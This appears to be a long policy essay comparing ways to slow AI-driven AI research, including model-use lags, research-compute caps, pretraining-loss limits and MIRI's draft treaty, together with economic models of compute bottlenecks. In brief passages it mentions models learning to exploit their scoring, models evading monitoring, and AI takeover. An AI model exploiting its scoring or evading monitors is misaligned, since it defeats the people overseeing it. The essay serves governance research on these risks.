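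If progress were measured only by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency had been tripling every year, a doubled rate would mean tripling every six months, or a ninefold gain each year. AI must also be the plausible cause of the speedup, so a laboratory that doubled its pace by buying far more chips would not meet the threshold.

This design has the advantage of leaving AI research alone until there is evidence of the acceleration that people fear. It doesn't punish a company for having a capable model that adds little to the pace of research. But the evidence comes only after progress has sped up, and the cause is hard to establish, because a laboratory with better AI researchers has good reason to buy them more chips. This is why people dispute whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR attributes 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share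 below half once the growth in research compute is included.

A threshold also slows research only if crossing it has consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. These measures may lead someone to slow down, but a doubled rate of progress does not in itself bar any model from research, whereas a nine-month lag would.

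### Objections and replies

Human researchers would continue to work under any of these rules, with help from older AI systems and as many chips as their company could buy. Supporters can accept this, since their aim is to prevent a runaway, and human-led research has not produced one. The objection about chips is harder to answer, because a research-ability limit leaves C free to grow, just as a compute cap leaves A free. A company could respond to a nine-month lag by using known methods to train much larger and more capable models.

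Another worry is that old models may already be good enough. Whether they are depends heavily on the length of the lag. If a nine-month lag had begun at the start of December 2026, Anthropic would have had to go back to models that finished training by about March. Claude's share of the company's research rose to about a quarter by August, and most of that rise came after March. A 60-day wait would have taken Anthropic back only to early October, after that rise. The comparison is rough, because staff have also learned to use the models better and would keep that skill. Still, it suggests that a nine-month lag would have removed a large part of AI's current contribution, while the waits now on offer would have removed little.

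This reply gets weaker with time. Once a laboratory has trained a model that can do all of its research, a nine-month lag delays that model's use by only nine months. A freeze set below that level would prevent the model's use for as long as the rule lasted. But someone would have to choose the level and measure every model against it, whereas a lag only requires setting a date. Both rules also depend on detecting forbidden use, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even delays to internal deployment need verified records of how companies use their compute.

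Finally, a limit on use creates an overhang, because the laboratory still owns the stronger model. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which deals with limits on training compute, argues that such a limit causes rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. Catching up would be easy under a limit on use, because the laboratory could switch its research agents to the stronger model without training a new one or buying chips. In the fast case in the table, the newest model is about 2.4 times as able as the permitted one, so research would speed up by that factor almost at once.

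Supporters can reply that a lag limits this overhang, because each model becomes available for AI research after nine months, and that a government could shorten the lag in steps instead of ending it overnight. Under a freeze, newer models never become available, so the gap between the newest model and the permitted one keeps growing. Gradual release does not stop a thief who takes the newest weights, or a company that breaks the rule, from using them for AI research immediately.

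## The case for limiting research compute or combining limits

A laboratory that breaks a required lag by using its newest model for AI research still needs chips to run the model and its experiments. Some researchers therefore see no need to choose between limiting compute and limiting research ability. Companies can use compute for AI research or for other purposes, so a government could ration only the compute used for research.

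A cap on research compute closes some gaps in the other limits. If only the total stock of chips were capped, a company could keep its research going by dropping customers, but this cap rules that out. It also covers the thousands of small experiments that fall below a per-run cap, and it slows research by humans as well as by AI. Tadepalli argues that the evidence from Anthropic favours this kind of cap, because growth in research compute explains so much of the company's recent acceleration.

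### Moving compute out of capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal has two parts. AI companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable and towards customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an example company:

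| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first row is broad. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts entirely as capabilities research, and so does running AI agents that help with that research. A laboratory that runs more agents therefore has fewer chips left for experiments. Dean and Larsen think the edge cases matter little as long as no company can make large capability gains with compute it reports under another heading.

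Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By comparison, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Such estimates depend on how much compute companies would otherwise spend on research, how strongly the pace of research depends on compute, and how far away the explosion is.

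A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, research speeds up with roughly the square root of research compute if labour stays constant. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% would then halve the pace, so an explosion that had been a year away would be two years away, and one that had been six months away would be delayed by only six months. The effect would be much larger if AI agents did nearly all the work, because the company would have to run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments. With both cut to less than a quarter of their previous level, a year's progress would take more than four years.

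The cap is a percentage, so it also allows more compute as a company's stock of chips grows. If the stock doubled every year, then after just over two years 15% of it would equal 66% of the original stock. The researchers would also keep finding better algorithms with whatever compute they had.

Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable arrangement in place, such as Plan A or an international agreement MIRI has proposed. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

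### Minimum shares and triggers

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 options included an earlier version of this idea, which set minimums for other uses instead of a maximum for research. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, a third of what Dean and Larsen's cap would allow for capabilities research alone.

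The August version deals more simply with work that is hard to classify. Auditors would check that the company had published all of its code and results, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether a project was really about safety. Publication removes most of the commercial reason to hide capabilities research in safety projects, but it would let competitors, including foreign ones, read about any capability gain that slipped through. A minimum for customers also doesn't prevent a customer from using the model for its own AI research.

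Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimums accordingly. These adjustments could account for growth in the chip stock, which a fixed percentage does not do. In an emergency, the government could set the customer share at 100%, which would effectively pause work on improving models.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators could do so competently. For example, independent assessors might hold each company below a 1% existential risk per month. A company could then get credit for choosing a safer algorithm, even if it was ten times less efficient. But a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and the assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. Lifland and colleagues accept that the subjectivity of these estimates makes the regime vulnerable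 to an incompetent or malicious government.

The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The government would give a company incentives to shift resources only if it crossed a threshold. The company's compute and staff would then move into applications of existing AI, or into research on safety and on society's resilience. IFP adds that under this policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

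Waiting for a trigger avoids slowing research that turns out to be safe. However, it requires agreement that the threshold has been reached, and IFP's own review of the evidence shows how hard agreement can be. In August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

All these proposals take most of the compute for safety from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers taking it from customers instead, using a model of a laboratory that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower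 to begin with. In both cases, the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

This suggests that a regulator might get most of the safety benefit without slowing the feedback loop. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and every capability milestone in the model has a deadline, which rules out long delays. The result also depends on safety research reliably reducing the danger. Someone who thinks researchers need several more years, however many chips they have, would have little reason to accept it.

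### Combining a research cap with a lag

In August, Lifland and colleagues recommended either minimum compute shares or a limit on which models may do AI research. By November, elifland and romeo leaned towards using both a cap on research compute and a lag or freeze, if politics allowed. They rated the cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and thought advocates should push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

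The two rules cover each other's weaknesses fairly well. A cap slows research immediately but still allows the newest model to help build its successor. A lag keeps the newest model out of that work, but without a cap, a company can use as much compute on research as it likes.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would combine limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and a limit on the speed of progress. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also "fairly easy to game". For instance, a company might describe a capabilities experiment as safety research. Leicht still wants governments to prepare such rules because he expects frightened politicians to act anyway. Without a worked-out policy, they might shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

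### A limit on pretraining loss

Another way to combine the limits is to restrict what compute and research ability produce together. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses with the proposal. Those losses have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

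Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

and perplexity = e^loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. If it gives only a quarter, the perplexity is 4 and the loss about 1.39. Lower numbers are better, so the limit would be a level of loss below which developers agree not to go. They would keep to it until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and could then agree on a new one.

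A laboratory can lower its pretraining loss by using more compute or a better method. A limit on how low the loss may go therefore caps effective compute, A × C (algorithmic efficiency times compute), at least for pretraining. If new methods were three times as efficient, a laboratory would reach the limit with a third of the compute. The loss limit would prevent the better model that a fixed compute cap would then permit, and nobody would need to measure algorithmic efficiency separately.

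The main problem is that a model can become much more capable without any change in its pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

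The figures for OpenAI's models are stronger evidence against a limit on loss. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The later o3 scored 149 with a loss of about 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by 12 points.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period. Pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A limit on pretraining loss set slightly below GPT-4's would have let OpenAI build its reasoning models without interruption. The same limit would restrict OpenAI more now, because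 its pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its measured loss through the way it trains a model or formats the test. For example, cutting text into smaller tokens makes each token easier to predict. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the losses themselves. Kaplan's other objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model that learns from scores may learn to exploit the scoring. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a related point from the reply, that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

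Anthropic would instead track several measures together, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly but are harder to turn into a single number that rival companies would accept.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more favourable, though they concede most of the problems. They argue that a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be useful, but less so than other proposals. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining and doesn't correspond to particular dangerous abilities.

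They also show how far a company could game the number. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still stay within the limit. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code or retraining the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

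Larsen and colleagues reply that people can amend an imperfect standard, and that the limit's failure to cover reinforcement learning makes it incomplete but not harmful. This is a fair defence of the limit as a first agreement between companies, but a weaker one of the limit as a brake on recursive self-improvement, because they also find it plausible that further training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Such a system could probably build more capable successors despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues would be much more supportive if the agreement also restricted the discovery of new pretraining algorithms.

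### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes a much stricter combination of a very low compute cap and a ban on some AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems and developing specialised ones, such as self-driving cars.

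The draft sets these limits on training and chips:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. This is a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap, and less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

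The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify. This is broader than a limit on AI's research ability because it also applies to human researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check the training runs they monitored for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

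Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that the treaty must limit both compute and algorithm research, because progress would continue through whichever was left unrestricted. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, the size of the clusters that inspectors must watch would fall by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

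By the draft's numbers, a hidden group of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so it poses little danger at first. After five years of threefold annual gains, the same capability would need only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The group could then train the model in about a week, with too little compute to require approval.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors can plan for a steady threefold gain each year, but a jump of that size might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly affect it.

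The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on acting early, and they wrote it before AI led a quarter of the work at Anthropic. They warn that once developers have trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, a government must control how people run models as well as how they train them. The draft mostly controls training, because controls on running models would be more invasive. It might still have worked as written in November 2025, but a version for the end of 2026 would probably need to restrict the use of existing models for AI research, for example through a freeze. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that no government was ready to sign such a treaty.

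### What builds up under each limit

Each of these limits leaves an overhang, but the stored resource differs, and so does the speed at which someone could use it. Larsen and colleagues distinguish overhangs of compute, algorithms and AI capability:

| Limit | What builds up | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Chips that serve customers | Reassigning the chips and then doing the research |
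| Loss limit | Training methods that companies may not fully use | A new pretraining run |
| Lag or freeze | Models that may not do AI research | Switching research agents to a newer model |

Unused chips are probably the least dangerous of these. If the example company went back from 20% to 66%, it would have 3.3 times as much research compute almost immediately, and its progress would speed up sharply. But it would still have to make the discoveries it had missed. If the cap had not changed how many chips it owned, it would return only to the pace it would have had anyway, from a less advanced starting point, and much of the delay would remain. It could catch up if extra revenue from customers had paid for more chips during the cap. Chips are also hard to steal in large numbers.

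A loss limit delays the use of discoveries while researchers keep making them. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years a company could have methods nine times as efficient as those behind its last permitted model. If the limit then ended, one large training run could bring the company close to where it would have been without the limit. Anyone who stole the methods could do the same with their own chips, and they would not have agreed to any limit. Somewhat fewer unused discoveries would build up under Pachocki's version than under a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining.

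A company could use the models held back by a lag or freeze even sooner, because it has already trained them.

MIRI's treaty would prevent most of the overhang in algorithms by banning the research, but it would leave the world's existing chips in place. A country that left the treaty with 100,000 H100s could use known methods to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the permitted amount, in about a month. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against it to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on other countries to detect and stop a violation in time.

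Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit a mistake only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments could lift a limit gradually or keep it in place. The risk is greater when several limits end together, because a company released from both a research cap and a lag could give better AI researchers several times as much compute on the same day.

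## Whether research labour can replace compute

How much any of these limits would slow research depends on how far research labour can replace compute. Where it can't, the feedback loop reaches a compute bottleneck, where more or better researchers add little because they lack the compute to run experiments. Most people who debate this use the same formula from economics but disagree about one number in it.

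### The production function and its ceiling

The formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which economists use to predict output from labour and physical capital. For AI research it reads

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start. The disputed number is p, which sets how easily one input can replace the other. K, L and Y are all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1, and Y = 5 means algorithms improve five times as fast as they do now.

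Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), instead of p. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and firms spend a growing share of their budget on whichever gets relatively cheaper. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and firms spend a growing share on whichever gets relatively more expensive, because they can't easily replace it with the other.

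Suppose that p is negative and that labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. A negative power of a huge number is close to zero, so the labour term (1 − a)L^p disappears and

Y → [aK^p]^(1/p) = a^(1/p) × K

This is a ceiling on the speed of research. With a = 0.5 and today's compute, it is 32 times today's speed at p = −0.2, 4 times at p = −0.5 and only 2 times at p = −1. The formula also gives the speed on the way there:

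| p | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling on research speed is proportional to research compute, K, so if a regulator halves compute, the ceiling halves too, however many AI researchers a laboratory has and however clever they are. This is the central formal argument for a compute cap. A cap also slows research more when labour is more plentiful. At p = −0.5, halving compute would slow today's research by 31%, but it would slow a laboratory with a hundred times the labour by 47%.

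The lower the ceiling is, the more reassuring this is. To guarantee that research never went faster than it does today, a regulator would have to remove half of research compute if p = −1, three quarters if p = −0.5 and about 97% if p = −0.2.

At p = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. It puts no ceiling on progress, so enough labour can make up for any cut in compute short of removing all of it. With p above zero, labour replaces compute even more easily, and a laboratory with no chips would still make some progress. AI research can't be done without any compute, but a positive p could still describe it well over a moderate range of inputs.

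The value of p also determines how much a limit on AI research ability would slow research. Suppose the limit held research labour at 10 times today's level when it would otherwise have reached 1,000 times. At p = −1 the limit would barely matter, since research would go 1.8 times as fast as today instead of 2.0 times. At p = 0 research would go 3.2 times as fast instead of 32 times.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the weight a, although a gets less attention than p. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if companies minimise their costs, the weight of each input equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. That would make a about two thirds, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to under 8 at p = −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 at p = −0.5.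 *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* in effect assumes that a is 1, which would mean that extra labour makes no difference.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, research compute and the price of renting compute. If companies minimise costs, then

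ln(research compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. This baseline version gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That corresponds to p of about 0.6, which makes labour a very good substitute for compute and implies no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, then multiplying by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the factor is 1,000. This frontier-experiments version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically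 indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

The two versions lead to different readings of the same history. One uses the price of compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages while the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it. Firms behave this way when compute can replace labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, the laboratories were spending more on an input that was getting relatively more expensive, which suggests they had no good replacement for it.

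Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about the same. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero.

The data can't settle the matter, mainly because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they spent on research. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the error drops out of the regression and does little harm, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both estimates. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier-experiments version is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which makes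 it hard to learn how laboratories substitute towards them. That version also uses training compute to explain research compute, which Whitfill and Wu had calculated from training compute. This probably accounts for some of its excellent fit.

Some of what the press report called training may also have been research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The other data are also imprecise. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages at most companies from job postings and salary websites.

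They reran the analysis several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the frontier-experiments version, since none of its estimates was distinguishably above zero. The baseline is less stable. It gave 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, and 1.49 for the years from 2020, but only 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An estimate below 1 means that compute and labour are weak complements. There would then be a ceiling on speed, though a very high one, at around 300 times today's speed if a = 0.5. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could also be exactly 1.

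Whitfill and Wu both helped write the newer paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It suggests that laboratories should give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

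The survey would probably reveal little about p. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone makes research 1.33 times as fast at p = −1, 1.41 times at p = 0 and 1.47 times at the baseline estimate of about 0.6. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these speeds. With a hundred times the labour, research would be about 2, 10 and 35 times as fast, and the differences would be easy to see. A laboratory could run that test with AI agents, since it can multiply their number far more easily than it can hire people. It would still need to give the teams enough time to find better ways of using the extra labour.

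### The case for a strong bottleneck

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that we should expect compute to hold back automated AI research unless there is good evidence otherwise. Epoch AI had previously estimated about even odds of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements keep accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips, if research needed only labour. Erdil and Barnett think that condition is probably false because research also needs data from experiments.

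One of their reasons is that labour and physical capital are complements elsewhere in the economy. They cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. With a = 0.5, this would limit AI research to between five and six times its present speed. They estimate that an explosion would stop before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett also compared AI with other kinds of software. AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is what we would expect if experiments drive progress, but they concede that it doesn't show how far labour could replace experiments. Rapid investment in AI could have increased both experimental compute and software progress.

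Their last piece of evidence is that researchers have been automating their own work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, and none of this led to an explosion. This was a reasonable observation when they made it in early 2025, but each of those tools automated a small part of the job, so it is weaker evidence about an AI system that can choose an experiment, run it and decide what to try next. Erdil and Barnett rate their evidence as low-quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research.

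### The case for a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of p for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling at about 2 to 100 times today's speed. He thinks p for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Davidson argues in part that the published estimates don't apply. They come from firms whose ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could increase labour by many thousands of times while compute stayed fixed. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory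 were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold speed-up is already about the maximum that the manufacturing estimate implies, and the survey did not cover abilities beyond the best human's.

Estimates of p are also higher over longer periods, possibly because firms given plenty of labour eventually invent ways of working that use it well. In a factory this can take years or decades. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks, so a bottleneck would weaken soon after it appeared. But they could reorganise only as fast as they learned what worked, and some of that learning would require experiments.

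Davidson's strongest point is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments that train models of a given capability. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, the ceiling becomes a^(1/p) × A × K, which rises with every improvement in algorithms. A cap on K would still slow research, but it would no longer set a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on the same mechanism and notes that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs.

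In the frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model, more efficient algorithms do not let a laboratory run more experiments near the frontier, because they raise the effective size of the largest training runs by the same factor as they raise effective research compute. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past ten years without any slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, although growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden some of the effect. The most valuable improvements may also be scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the size of the training run.

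Davidson also thinks economists' estimates imply ceilings that are too low to be believable. If laboratories had unlimited superintelligent researchers, he thinks, their work would surely go more than ten times as fast, because they could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, fix inefficient code and think of better ideas. A washing machine factory has no close equivalent to these methods. But he starts from an intuition about the answer and works backwards to p. Someone who thinks that experiments are the main constraint can accept a low ceiling, as Davidson acknowledges.

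He put a 10–40% chance on effective training compute increasing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He also argues that it makes little difference in the early stages whether p is −0.2 or 0. The table above suggests that this holds for a while. With ten times the labour the speeds are 2.8 and 3.2, but with a thousand times the labour they are 10 and 32, either of which a regulator might reasonably consider far too fast.

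### Working through a cut in research compute

Dean and Larsen's example company would reduce capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, which is about 30% of the previous level. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research gives a formula that can estimate the effect:

research speed = S^0.55 × K^0.45

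S is how fast the researchers work, relative to today. The formula is the Cobb-Douglas case, which has no ceiling. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both the researchers' speed and their compute doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli uses the same exponents for Anthropic. Greenblatt expects the formula to hold roughly for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

With K at 0.3 and researchers working at the same speed as before, research goes at 0.3^0.45, or about 58% of its former speed. To make up the loss, S^0.55 would have to rise to 1/0.58, so researchers would have to work about 2.7 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. The table adds these, along with the CES function at a = 0.5:

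| Assumption | Speed after the cut | Labour needed to restore the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents 0.7 for labour, 0.3 for compute | 70% | 1.7 times |
| Exponents 0.55 and 0.45 | 58% | 2.7 times |
| Exponents 0.3 and 0.7 | 43% | 17 times |
| CES, p = −0.2 | 53% | 4.9 times |
| CES, p = −0.5 | 50% | 33 times |
| CES, p = −1 | 46% | No amount is enough |

In the three CES rows, the cut slows research by about the same amount at first, but how long the slowdown would last as AI researchers kept improving differs greatly. If 2.7 times the labour is enough, a few better models might cancel the cut. At p = −1 the new ceiling is 60% of the old speed, so no model could cancel it. A regulator would therefore learn little about whether the cap would keep working from how much a laboratory slowed down in the months after a cut.

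Greenblatt uses "2.7 times the labour" to mean the same people working 2.7 times as fast. Hiring 2.7 times as many people would achieve less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for each other's results. If doubling the number of researchers is equivalent to making them work only 2^0.6 (about 1.5) times as fast, a value that Forethought uses, a laboratory would need about five times as many researchers to match the 2.7-fold increase in speed.

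These figures cover only algorithmic progress. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If training compute kept growing as before, overall progress after the cut would continue at about 72% of its former speed. If a cap on the total stock of chips also stopped that growth, overall progress would slow to about 39% of its former speed.

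A cut in compute also reduces the number of AI agents a laboratory can run, and agents have been using a growing share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company also has to cut its agents to 30% of their former number. If a change in the number of agents affects research as much as the same proportional change in their speed, research falls to 30% of its former pace. With the allowance for duplicated effort, it falls to about 39%. A company that relied on people would keep 58% of its pace. To recover, the automated company would need better agents or ones that take less compute to run.

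### When growth at fixed compute speeds up

The production function gives the speed of research at a single moment. Its later speed also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this with the returns parameter r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research labour put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of software then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, so the acceleration gradually stops.

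In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to about 4, because better software also makes AI researchers more capable and because the data leave out improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 1.2 with three adjustments, two for the lack of growth in compute and one for diminishing returns. With their median assumption about duplicated effort, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 37% more if r is 0.4.

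Their simulation starts when a laboratory can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at once, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden then give these probabilities:

- about 60% that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while
- about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happens within one year
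- about 20% that more than ten years of progress happens within one year

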